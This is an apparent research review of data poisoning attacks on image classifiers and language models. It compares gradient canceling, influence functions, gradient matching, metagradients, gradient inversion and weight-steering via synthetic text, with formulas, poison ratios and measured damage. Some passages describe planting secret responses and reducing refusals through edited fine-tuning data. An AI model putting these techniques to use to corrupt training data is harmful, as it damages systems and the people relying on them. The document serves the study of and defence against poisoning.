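At a poisoning ratio of 0.03, gradient canceling lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points. Two earlier methods lowered it by 5.54 and 6.01 points with the same amount of poison, so part of the gap between poisoning and direct corruption came from weak attacks rather than from a limit on what data can do. The loss was serious, but the model did not collapse and still classified about 81% of the test images correctly. Letting the attacker replace clean images instead of adding to them made little difference on the digits, where the convolutional network lost 9.62 points with replacement and 9.55 with addition.

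The attack did 63% of the damage of direct corruption with about a fortieth of the poison required by τ. The threshold determines whether training can reach the target exactly, but a model can be considerably damaged without reaching it. Koh and colleagues had similarly observed that aiming for a very harmful but unreachable target sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a milder one.

The values of τ in the table are also less strict than they look. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the formula for two classes because it predicted their results better, but all these datasets have more than two. The limit they can prove for ten classes is about four times lower, or roughly 0.33 for the ResNet-18. In one of their own results, τ was 2.33 for a digit classifier that an earlier attack had produced at a ratio of only 1, so the two-class figure can be too high. The provable limit for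 that classifier is about 0.6, which is consistent with the attack's success at that ratio.

A less confident target is also easier to approach on real data. Halving every weight of the damaged logistic regression model leaves its accuracy unchanged but lowers τ from 1.15 to 0.54. With the halved weights as the target and a ratio of 0.03, the poison reduced accuracy by 44.11 points instead of 22.97.

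### Poison that has to look valid

Gradient canceling does considerably less damage when the poisoned images must have valid pixel values. On the digits, clipping pixel values to the range of the clean data reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 9.55 points to 5.87 at a poisoning ratio of 0.03.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) froze all of an image classifier except its last layer and poisoned only the training of that layer. Unrestricted poison at a ratio of 0.03 lowered accuracy by 29.54 points, but its pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal, and the images looked like noise. When the poisoned images had to stay within the normal pixel range and resemble real photographs, accuracy fell by only 2.50 points.

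That number is smaller more because effective valid poison is hard to find than because valid poison can do only limited damage. The same experiment included a staged attack that first computes harmful internal features and then searches for realistic images that produce them. One version caused a drop of 12.44 points while keeping pixel values roughly in the normal range. Developers should reject impossible inputs, since the check takes almost no compute and rules out the most efficient poison, but they also need other protections.

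### Why cancellation is not arrival

For a neural network, meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because Lu and colleagues derive it from the last layer alone. The full condition requires the gradients to cancel in every layer at once, and changing one pixel of a poisoned image alters the gradients in all of them. On TinyImageNet the provable threshold is about 0.1, but at that ratio the attack did only 16.11 points of damage, compared with 24.77 for the target itself.

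The attacker also has to know g(μ), the average gradient of the clean data at the damaged parameters. Lu and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training set and the victim's architecture, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. Someone with similar data could estimate the gradient, but any error in the estimate leaves a gradient at the target that the poison doesn't cancel. At a low poisoning ratio, a few very strong samples have to balance the clean data, so errors in how those samples behave matter too.

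Even if the gradients cancel perfectly at the target, training may not reach it. Cancellation is enough when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), because the gradient then vanishes only at the minimum. For such losses, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) proves that an attack that adds poisoned points one at a time brings the trained model ever closer to its target, given suitable regularisation (a penalty on large weights). It also proves a lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed to reach each target, though Lu and colleagues remark that this bound may be hard to compute even for logistic regression.

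A neural network's loss has zero gradient at many points, so making the gradient vanish at a chosen point doesn't ensure that training will end there. For example, the one-parameter loss ¼(w² − 1)² has gradient w³ − w, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Training that starts at 0.5 moves away from the peak at 0 and settles at 1. It never reaches −1, although the loss is equally low there. An attacker who had made the gradient vanish at −1 or 0 would have achieved nothing. Lu and colleagues note that their definition could include requirements on curvature or stability, but they leave these out. Their accuracy figures come from networks retrained from scratch, so the damage is real, but a similar loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the retrained network has the target's weights.

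*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) works forwards from the start of training, keeping a range of possible values for every parameter. Each training step calculates the largest and smallest gradients that any permitted poison could cause, for any parameter values in the current ranges, and widens the ranges to match. The final ranges contain every state that permitted poison could produce, so an attacker limited to such poison cannot drive the model to a damaged state outside them.

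If the attacker can add arbitrary samples, the method works only when the developer caps the size of each sample's gradient. A cap works much like the built-in limit of logistic regression. In the least-squares example, where the clean gradient is −2, any ratio would be enough without a cap, but capping every gradient at 10 means the attacker needs a ratio of at least 0.2.

The ranges overstate what an attacker can do because they assume the worst poison for every parameter at once, which no actual dataset could achieve. They become looser as networks grow and are particularly loose for classifiers with more than two classes. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small network that sorts retinal scans into normal and abnormal. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's until about 600 of the 6,000 scans in each batch could have false labels. Nothing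 comparable exists for a model with billions of parameters and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

### From images to text

A large vocabulary also weakens the reachability threshold. With two classes, one poisoned sample can offset at most 0.278 of ⟨w, g(μ)⟩. Under Lu and colleagues' general formula, this maximum rises to 1.10 for ten classes and about 8.4 for 100,000, a plausible vocabulary size for a language model. For the same value of ⟨w, g(μ)⟩, the poisoning ratio that the theory can prove necessary is therefore about 30 times lower with 100,000 classes than with two. These maxima assume that an attacker can feed any values into the model's last layer. An attacker who writes text can only choose tokens from a fixed list, which restricts those values like a strict range check, so the amount of poison needed is probably higher than the formula implies.

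The fixed list of tokens also rules out gradient canceling in its original form. An attacker cannot improve a sentence by small steps along a gradient, as they could with the brightness of a pixel, because there are no intermediate values between tokens. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this obstacle, developed for a harmless purpose. Many developers publish a model's weights before and after fine-tuning but keep the fine-tuning data secret, and Morris and colleagues wanted to find public text that would have a similar effect. Their method selects existing documents whose combined gradient points from the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

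The selected text reproduced part of the effect. In a test on sorting news articles into four topics, a model trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages, labeled by the fine-tuned model, reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. In a test with 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, the selected passages gave 60%, compared with 88% for the real data. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, perplexity was 2.30 with selected text, 3.31 with random text and 2.01 with the original data.

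Steering a language model to a damaged state would be harder than this. Morris and colleagues aimed at weights that ordinary training had already produced, so they knew that suitable data existed, but training on text may not be able to reproduce the weights of a network damaged by direct editing. They also trained only on the selected documents. An attacker who can only add to someone else's corpus would have to find documents whose gradients keep offsetting those of the clean text.

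## How are the most damaging training samples computed?

Gradient canceling requires the attacker to pick a damaged model first and then look for data that would hold training there. An attacker can instead leave the final weights open and search directly for the data that makes the trained model perform worst. The problem is then to find the poison P that maximises

L_test(θ(P)), where θ(P) = argmin L_train(θ; clean data + P)

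Here L_test is the loss on ordinary test data, and argmin gives the parameters that minimise the training loss. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation, the victim's training, is nested inside another.

In a very simple model, the inner level can be solved with algebra. Suppose the model has one parameter w and each sample is a number x with loss ½(w − x)². Training then sets w to the average of the samples. If 99 clean samples average zero and the attacker adds one at x, then w = x/100, and the average loss on the clean samples rises by ½(x/100)². That is 0.005 for x = 10 and 0.5 for x = 100. The most damaging sample is therefore the most extreme value the developer will accept.

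A neural network has no such formula, so the attacker has to train on a candidate set of poison to find out what it does. The larger Olmo 3 model took 56 days to train, and at that rate testing 100 candidates one after another would take 15 years. Even if training were fast, trial and error would be hopeless because even a small image has thousands of pixel values to choose. The attacker needs a gradient that gives the effect of every pixel on the final model, and calculating it requires working backwards through every training step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the direct method would have to store terabytes of intermediate results even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits.

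Published attacks avoid this cost in different ways, and what each one gives up largely determines the damage it can do.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's parameters and outputs would change if one training sample were given more or less weight, without any retraining. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to neural networks. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl whose shape is given by the Hessian, H. Adding a copy of sample z to n training samples tilts the bowl slightly, and its lowest point moves by

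Δθ ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The loss on a test sample then changes by about

−(1/n) · ∇ℓ(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A sample does harm when this number is positive. To estimate the effect of editing a sample rather than adding one, the attacker replaces ∇ℓ(z) with the gradient after the edit minus the gradient before it. For an image, the derivative of this expression with respect to each pixel gives the direction to change that pixel.

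Parameter sensitivity enters the calculation through H⁻¹, so for gradients of the same size, a sample has more effect through flat directions than through sharply curved ones. Koh and Liang describe the curvature as the "resistance" of the other training samples. Larger gradients on the sensitive parameters can make up for this resistance, as in the earlier model with curvatures of 100 and 1.

Koh and Liang saw the preference for flat directions in practice. They froze all but the last layer of a large image network and trained that layer on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Targeting one test image at a time, they then used the formula to edit training images so slightly that the stored 8-bit pictures stayed the same. Editing one training image flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images, editing two flipped 77%, and editing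 ten flipped all but one. The edits moved the training images in directions along which the other images varied little, so few of the others counteracted the change. They expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

The most useful images to edit were ambiguous or mislabeled ones, which have a high loss and so a large gradient. One photograph contained both a dog and a fish, and an invisible change to it flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog.

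Changing a chosen prediction is much easier than lowering accuracy in general, and the formula helps to explain why. The gradient on a single test image is usually far from zero. Averaged over ordinary test data, it is close to zero after training, so the formula predicts that hardly any sample will have much effect. The remaining damage comes from the quadratic term ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ, which for one added sample is

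(1/2n²) · ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The 1/n² factor makes the damage from any one sample tiny in a large dataset, so general damage requires many poisoned samples that push in the same direction. The curvature is again inverted. In the averaging example, too, damage grows with the square of x, so the first small step away from zero does almost no damage.

Koh and Liang estimated the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient directly, which takes repeated passes over the data but avoids calculating the full Hessian. In logistic regression, where the theory holds, their estimates closely matched the results of removing samples and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 in a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, but that network had only 2,616 parameters.

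### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, dispense with the curvature altogether. Their attacker wants a model to put one particular image, the target, in the wrong class. Adding the target to the training set with the wrong label would do it, but a person checking the data might notice. The attacker instead makes tiny edits to correctly labeled images of the wrong class, so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as the mislabeled target would have done. The edits minimise

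1 − cos(∇ℓ_target, Σ ∇ℓ(poisonᵢ))

where ∇ℓ_target is the gradient for the target with its wrong label, and the sum runs over the poisoned images. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For a target gradient of (3, 4), poison with a gradient of (6, 8) is perfect and poison with a gradient of (4, −3) is useless.

The attacker calculates all this at a single set of weights, taken from a model already trained on clean data. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training, and the steps are small enough, training will also lower the attacker's loss until its gradient vanishes. Alignment at one set of weights doesn't guarantee alignment at all the others a new run passes through, but in their measurements the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on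 the poisoned data. On clean data, it turned negative after the first phase.

The attack takes little computation because it needs only one trained model and the poisoned images. An earlier method, MetaPoison, approximated the two-level problem by following a few training steps in each of 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to 8,893 passes through the training data. They also estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 days on one processor, while gradient matching took less than four hours. When one in every 2,000 ImageNet training images was edited, a newly trained network misclassified the target 80% of the time.

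The poison works less well on networks unlike the attacker's own. On a standard benchmark of small photographs, poison made with one kind of network succeeded in 45% of trials against the same kind, 36% against a similar design and 8% against a less similar one. Using all three designs to make the poison raised the 8% to 35%. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's automated training service, whose model design they didn't know. In one of five runs, the wrong class became the service's top prediction for the target.

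None of this damages a model's general ability, and Geiping and colleagues stress that accuracy on other images barely changes. *Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to language model pretraining, with a similarly narrow aim. It teaches a model a secret response that never appears in the training text, which could help a dataset's owner catch someone who trained on it without permission. To work with text, the method gives every position a probability for each token in the vocabulary, adjusts these probabilities using gradients, and then samples the tokens from them.

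### Metagradients

A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's final performance with respect to its training data or settings, taken through the training run. It is the gradient needed to solve the two-level problem. If training reached the exact minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, the metagradient would reduce to a formula containing H⁻¹, as in an influence function. Engstrom and colleagues calculate it without that assumption by working backwards through the actual training steps.

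Their algorithm saves memory by storing only a few of the model's intermediate states and rerunning training to recover the others when needed. For a run of 10,000 steps, it could hold around 40 states at a time instead of 10,000, but this would take about five training runs' worth of computation. Each backward step also takes two to three times as much computation as the backward pass in ordinary training. The attacker has to repeat the whole procedure for each improvement to the poison.

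Even an exact gradient is not always useful. With standard training methods, a tiny change to the data can alter the course of training, and the metagradients were often infinite. Engstrom and colleagues made the outcome respond more smoothly by adjusting the network's design, for example by moving its normalisation layers, which slightly reduced accuracy.

They then attacked general accuracy directly, using CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5%, as long as every pixel stayed within the normal range. Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. Each time they measured the damage, they trained a new network from a random start on reshuffled data, so the poison did not depend on a single training run.

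Gradient canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same restrictions. Lu and colleagues had reported much larger drops with it. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisoned images be valid. Another likely reason is that gradient canceling, unlike a metagradient, does not measure where training actually ends up.

The attacker in this experiment had considerable advantages, because it knew the training set and training procedure and the victim used the specially smoothed network. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poison into the training set of an ordinary network, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about 70% of the damage carried over. The attack could also relabel the poisoned images, including with mixtures of several classes. A developer whose dataset gives each image exactly one class could automatically reject mixed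 labels, and the experiment doesn't show how much damage would remain without them.

Metagradients work with language models of moderate size. Engstrom and colleagues used them to choose helpful fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, from a pool of about 270,000 examples. Accuracy rose from 41.2% with all the data to 42.5% with the selected data on a general knowledge test, and from 35.2% to 36.7% on a reasoning test. They suggest that the same method could alter text so that training on it is no longer useful, but they did not try this, and their poisoning results are all for small images.

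### Gradient inversion

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) avoids the two-level problem by letting the attacker act at every training step. The attacker sees the model's current weights, decides which gradient would do the most harm, searches for images that produce it, and adds them to the next batch. The attacker doesn't have to predict how training will go because it can adjust the poison along the way.

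The technique comes from research on privacy. In federated learning, participants send gradients instead of their data, and researchers had shown that an eavesdropper can often reconstruct the original images from those gradients. Unlike a gradient computed from real images, a malicious gradient may have no images that produce it, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of parameters in most networks.

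Bouaziz and colleagues tried three objectives. The attacker uses similar data of its own to estimate g_clean, the average gradient of clean data, and g_all is the average gradient after the poison is added.

- Gradient ascent minimises cos(g_all, g_clean), so that each step undoes learning.
- The orthogonal attack minimises cos²(g_all, g_clean), so that steps lead nowhere useful.
- "Little is enough" aims for a poison gradient of g_clean − zσ, where σ is the standard deviation of each parameter's gradient across samples and z sets the size of the push.

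Reversing the average gradient with 1% poison requires a poisoned gradient more than 99 times as large as the clean one, and real images seldom produce one that large. With 1% poison, the gradient ascent and orthogonal attacks slowed training only slightly. The third attack made training diverge in three of four runs, and accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level. Every poisoned image was valid. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning to make a neural network completely useless.

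The third objective is unintentionally connected to parameter sensitivity. Late in training, when average gradients are small, σ is roughly the square root of the average squared gradient, which is the quantity usually used to approximate Fisher information. The attack therefore pushes hardest on the parameters that rank as most important by Fisher information. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether this is why the attack succeeds, and the size of the push may matter more.

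The results with Adam support this. Adam is an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, and developers train most language models with it or a close relative. When attackers could submit gradients directly, 1% malicious gradients reduced accuracy to chance even under Adam. With 20% poisoned images, the best accuracy on held-out images fell only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, though training took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach that accuracy instead of 4. Such a delay could be expensive in a large training run, but the resulting model still works.

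The attack also weakened when the poisoned images had to stay close to real photographs, and stopping training early limited the harm. Vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models, needed much more poison and suffered less. An attacker's greatest obstacle is access, because someone who plants pages on the web cannot see a model's weights during training or write new pages for each batch. A participant in federated learning comes much closer to that access. Bouaziz and colleagues leave the use of a surrogate model to future work.

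### Influence functions on language models

Influence functions are the only approach of this kind that researchers have tested extensively on language. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses them to edit existing training samples so that the retrained model favours an output the attacker chose. It replaces H with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately, and adds a constant to the curvature so that nearly flat directions don't dominate the result. The method finds the samples with the most influence on the chosen output and edits them in the direction the formula gives.

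On CIFAR-10, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 45,000 training images and repeated the last of ten passes through the data. The probability the model gave to the chosen class for a test image rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which the model picked that class rose from 10% to 37%. In the initial 10%, the chosen class was mostly also the correct one. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. Sometimes the edits worked about as well as inserting 100 mislabeled copies of the test image.

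The edited images also had a weak effect on a different type of network. They transferred better from a plain convolutional network to a residual one than the other way round, and much better for some pairs of classes than for others.

The effect was very small on text. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on short children's stories, then changed about a tenth of the tokens in 100 of the last 64,000 documents to make it predict one animal where another belonged, such as "cat" in place of "bee". The chosen animal usually became somewhat more likely, but the model's top prediction changed at only 0.1% of the relevant positions. In a separate test with a small model that had learned a letter-shifting cipher, the edits barely affected answers the model was already confident about. A good model predicts grammar and common facts with confidence, so this limit matters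 for attacks on core capabilities. The effects also faded with longer retraining, and Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pretraining or later training stages.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has an objective closer to general damage, though its purpose is defensive. It is meant to help a company stop rivals from training their own "student" models on the reasoning its model writes out. One of its methods estimates how much the student's test loss would rise if a different token replaced a given one. It multiplies the gradient of that loss by the difference between the two tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. This estimate is linear, so it may be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping a whole token.

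### How far to trust the estimates

Influence estimates may also fail on language models because they are inaccurate. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the minimum moves only slightly. *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a forum post, points out that most deep learning runs stop before they converge, so the formula describes a state the model never reaches.

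In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the predictions of influence functions on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Then they retrained each model with those examples either deleted or counted twice, which is the kind of change whose effects influence functions are supposed to predict. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Varying the weight of the examples didn't produce a steady trend either.

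Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers with refusals, the models declined to answer more often, and when they replaced them with attempts to answer, the models declined less often. Both shifts were larger than those from rewriting random examples. Influence scores can therefore help identify which examples to rewrite, even when they are poor predictors of the effect of reweighting. The advantage over random examples was less consistent for refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, rewriting the selected examples lowered the refusal score from 0.84 to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples, but on another the two results were almost the same. In the main experiment, general abilities did not systematically decline, so these edits changed one behaviour without damaging the model's core capabilities.

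Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reached a similar result by removing data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and used EK-FAC to find those responsible for habits such as bold formatting or presenting both sides of an argument. Removing the top 10% or 25% usually changed the habits no more than removing random examples. Inaccurate estimates may not be the only reason, because simpler ways of choosing examples, including asking another language model, also failed for most habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had picked up many of these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-style data would bring them out. If so, the effect is spread over the whole dataset rather than controlled by a small set of samples.

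### Comparing the methods

The attackers in the table have different aims and different access, so the percentages don't rank the attacks. Only the metagradient, gradient inversion and gradient canceling attacks are designed to cause general damage.

| Method | What the attacker knows | Cost | Data tested | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | Trained weights and training data | Curvature estimates, with retraining after each round of edits | Photographs, last layer only | One edited image flips 57% of chosen predictions |
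| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | Model design and a trained model of that kind | Under four processor hours for ImageNet | Photographs | Editing 0.05% of images flips a chosen prediction 80% of the time |
| Metagradients (Engstrom and colleagues) | Training data and training procedure | Several training runs' worth for each improvement | Small photographs | 2.5% poison cuts accuracy from 92.4% to 78% |
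| Gradient inversion (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Weights at every step, plus similar data | A new search at every training step | Small photographs | 1% poison cuts accuracy to chance in three of four runs, but not under Adam |
| Infusion (Rosser and colleagues) | A surrogate model and representative data | Curvature estimates and a search for each edited sample | Small photographs, ciphers, short stories | Chosen class rises from 10% to 37% of predictions; 0.1% of word predictions flip |
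| Gradient canceling, as tested by Engstrom and colleagues | Clean data and model design | One search for a fixed target | Small photographs | 2.5% valid poison costs under one point of accuracy |

The two methods that did serious general damage under realistic limits on the images also follow the victim's training most closely. One recalculates the whole run, and the other monitors it live. Both would be difficult to use against a language model, because pretraining runs are too long to repeat for each improvement to the poison and outsiders cannot see the weights during training. Fine-tuning an openly released model is a more plausible setting for metagradients because the runs are short, but the attacker would still have to know or guess the rest of the data and the training procedure.

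## Does aiming data at the most important parameters do more damage?

The methods described so far compute poison from the loss, a harmful gradient or a complete damaged model, not from a list of sensitive parameters. An attacker who started from such a list would be making three separate assumptions: that the model depends on those parameters, that training data can change them, and that changing them is the most efficient way to do harm.

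Deleting weights or neurons tests only whether the model depends on them. Qin and colleagues found that the same few neurons were critical in base, instruction-tuned and specialised versions of two large models. But a neuron can stay critical whether or not its weights have changed, so the result doesn't show how far training data could change those weights.

### A QR code in the weights

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that data can steer chosen weights. The researchers wrote a QR code into the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by training it on paraphrased Wikipedia articles.

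A second language model, the generator, writes the paraphrases. GPT-2 trains on them, and the researchers measure how well a 21-by-21 patch of its output weights matches the QR code. They then calculate a metagradient, which estimates how much the match would have improved if each paraphrase had counted slightly more in training. They use this estimate as the paraphrase's reward in reinforcement learning, so the generator becomes more likely to write text that improves the match. Without a separate score for each paraphrase, a training run on nearly 100,000 of them would give the generator only one number to learn from. The researchers then reset GPT-2 to its original weights and repeat the cycle. Thrush and colleagues call this method Dataset Policy Gradient.

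Each square of the code is black or white depending on whether the corresponding weight rose or fell. After 200 cycles, training for 96 steps on the generator's text produced a scannable code. A smaller test wrote the number 67 into a patch of 42 weights, and the final paraphrases still read like normal, if clumsy, summaries of the articles.

The result of the smaller test also depended heavily on the optimiser. With Adam and metagradients that covered all 96 training steps, all 42 weights moved in the right direction, though only on a second attempt with different articles. Metagradients that covered only one or eight steps gave less accurate patterns. Plain gradient descent failed at every learning rate tried. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient reduces to an influence estimate, the product of two gradients. Adam adds terms because it rescales the step for each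 weight.

These runs used plain gradient descent both to score the paraphrases and to train the final model, so the failure has two possible explanations. The scores may have been poor, or the optimiser may not have moved the chosen weights enough. Another experiment, which aimed to improve a Llama model's predictions of Spanish text, suggests that such scores have some value. After final training with Adam, text from a generator trained on plain-gradient scores cut perplexity from 204 to 54, and text from one trained on Adam scores cut it to 31.

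The QR code result falls far short of demonstrating an attack on core capabilities. Thrush and colleagues ran the experiment once and don't report how well GPT-2 worked afterwards. They chose the patch arbitrarily, not because the model depended on it. It holds 441 of the model's 124 million weights, and success depended only on the direction in which each weight changed. The training steps were so small that 96 of them could move a weight by at most about 0.0005. The researchers also knew GPT-2's exact starting weights, could retrain it 200 times, and trained it only on the generator's text.

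A broader goal made the text easy to spot. When Thrush and colleagues rewarded the generator for shrinking the entire output matrix, its paraphrases became strings of unrelated words, and the matrix still shrank only slightly. The reward did not favour readable text, and one that did might have kept the paraphrases readable.

Sosnin and colleagues also steered individual parameters in a small network trained on household electricity data. Their simulated attacker altered the training inputs at every step to push two randomly chosen parameters in various directions. The parameters shifted as intended during training but stayed within the ranges the researchers' method had calculated. An attacker can therefore use data to move chosen parameters, at least in small models under closely controlled conditions.

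### What training does to super weights

An attacker cannot use training data to alter a super weight if the developer's fine-tuning method freezes the matrix that contains it. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains small low-rank additions to some of them. The average size of the super weights changed by only 0.03%. However, the additions applied to the attention matrices, whereas super weights are in the down-projection, which stayed frozen. The result therefore doesn't show whether data could change super weights if the down-projection were trained.

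In the reverse experiment, Subramanian and colleagues froze everything except the weights they had identified as super weights. They trained these on 2,251 four-choice science questions, where random guessing scores about 25%.

| What training could change | OLMo-1B accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 60.65% |
| 100 selected weights | 25.30% |
| 4,096 selected weights | 26.30% |
| Selected weights and their neighbours, about 36,900 in all | 25.59% |
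| 4,096 random weights in the same matrices | 64.18% |
| The whole down-projection, through a low-rank addition | 68.77% |

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model also fell, from 73.3% to about 26%, when training could change only the selected weights. The training questions were ordinary and had correct answers, so harmless data ruined both models when training was restricted in this way. In the smaller model, the selected weights changed by 8% on average. The random weights probably moved about as far in absolute terms, since Adam tends to take steps of similar size for all weights, yet training them improved the model.

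This is the strongest experimental sign that moving important weights does more harm than moving others. But the random control is a single run on one model, and the paper contradicts itself about how the important weights were selected, describing a ranking by magnitude in one passage and the use of activation spikes in another. Since Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in any model, even the set of 100 must consist mostly of other weights.

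More importantly, someone who supplies data can't freeze the rest of the model. When training could change the whole down-projection, including the super weights, accuracy rose. Subramanian and colleagues argue that a super weight amplifies a signal that the surrounding weights are adapted to, so changing it alone disrupts the layer, while changing the whole layer can keep the parts working together. Data designed to do harm might still damage a model through its super weights during full fine-tuning, but this experiment doesn't test that.

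### Do optimisers protect important weights?

Subramanian and colleagues also argue that optimisers hold back changes to super weights automatically. Each weight in a matrix multiplies an input x and adds the result to an output y. The loss L has these derivatives with respect to the weight:

gradient = (∂L/∂y) · x

curvature = (∂²L/∂y²) · x²

Suppose the input to a super weight is M times as large as a typical input. The super weight's gradient is then M times as large as that of a typical weight contributing to the same output, and its curvature is M² times as large. An optimiser that divides the gradient by the curvature therefore moves the super weight only 1/M as far as the typical weight.

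The proof applies to that kind of optimiser, known as second-order. Adam instead divides by the recent size of the gradient, so its steps are roughly equal for all weights, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of optimiser makes a large difference. The table uses their formulas with M = 10 to compare one step for the super weight with one step for a typical weight. The last column counts only the part of the loss that comes from curvature.

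| Optimiser | Distance moved | Change in output | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Adam | The same | 10 times | 100 times |
| Second-order | One tenth | The same | The same |

Adam therefore doesn't protect a super weight from a harmful step. Clean data can protect it if training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data continues long enough. The clean data's stronger pull on the important weight then offsets the poison's stronger push, as in the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1.

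In this simplified picture, targeting important parameters helps the attacker when training is short or contains little clean data, but the advantage disappears over a long training run on mixed data. Such an attack should therefore work better during fine-tuning.

Measurements give the curvature argument only weak support. Subramanian and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, where the largest inputs were typically 5 to 10 times the average and about 50 times in a few layers. If the theory is right, curvature in the typical layers should be up to 100 times as high at super weights as at other weights. Across 240 pairs of a candidate super weight and a random weight, the median ratio was 0.86, so the candidate had the lower curvature in more than half the pairs. The mean was 2.48 and the maximum 74.5. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to noisy estimates and regard the trend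 as confirmation, but a few extreme pairs account for that trend. They also took three candidates from every layer, and a model usually has only a handful of super weights, so most of the candidates were probably not super weights.

### Why the loss already accounts for importance

Even if data can move a model's most important parameters, an attacker may gain nothing by singling them out. To first order, one training step on a poisoned sample changes the test loss by

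ΔL ≈ −η · Σ aᵢbᵢ

where η is the learning rate, aᵢ is the gradient of the test loss for parameter i, and bᵢ is the gradient of the poisoned sample for the same parameter. A large aᵢ means that the test loss is sensitive to the parameter, and a large bᵢ means that the sample moves it a long way. An attacker who maximises ΔL is already weighing both.

Take a model with two parameters and test gradients of 10 and 1, so that the first parameter matters ten times as much. The attacker can choose among three samples:

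| Sample | Gradient for the important parameter | Gradient for the other | Rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 10η |
| B | 0 | −5 | 5η |
| C | −0.8 | −4 | 12η |

An attacker who looks only at the important parameter picks A because it moves that parameter furthest, but looking at the loss would lead them to pick C, which does more damage by moving both parameters.

For general damage to a trained model, the average test gradient is close to zero, so the curvature determines how much each parameter counts. If the parameters don't interact, the step raises the loss by ½η² · Σ Hᵢbᵢ², where Hᵢ is the curvature for parameter i. A metagradient also accounts for later training, which may pull parameters back towards their original values.

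With a perfect search, a list of important parameters wouldn't help an attacker who already used the loss, because the search would find any poison that the list would lead to. Real searches are far from perfect, and a list might make them easier. For example, removing any three of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct barely raised perplexity, so the gradient of the intact model probably contains little information about the collapse that follows when all four are removed. An attacker who knew about these neurons in advance could target all four, which a search that followed the loss might never do.

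### The nearest comparisons

We know of no direct comparison between poison guided by sensitivity and poison guided by the loss, although one may exist. The closest results come from Lu and colleagues, who used gradient canceling to target two kinds of damaged digit classifier. The first kind had weights corrupted directly by following the gradient of the loss. The second kind was produced by an older poisoning attack, which followed the loss through training and used as much poison as clean data.

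The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at a poisoning ratio of 0.03.

| Classifier | Older attack | Gradient canceling, aimed at the older attack's outcome | Gradient canceling, aimed at corrupted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.66 | 22.97 |
| Fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.39 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.98 | 9.55 |

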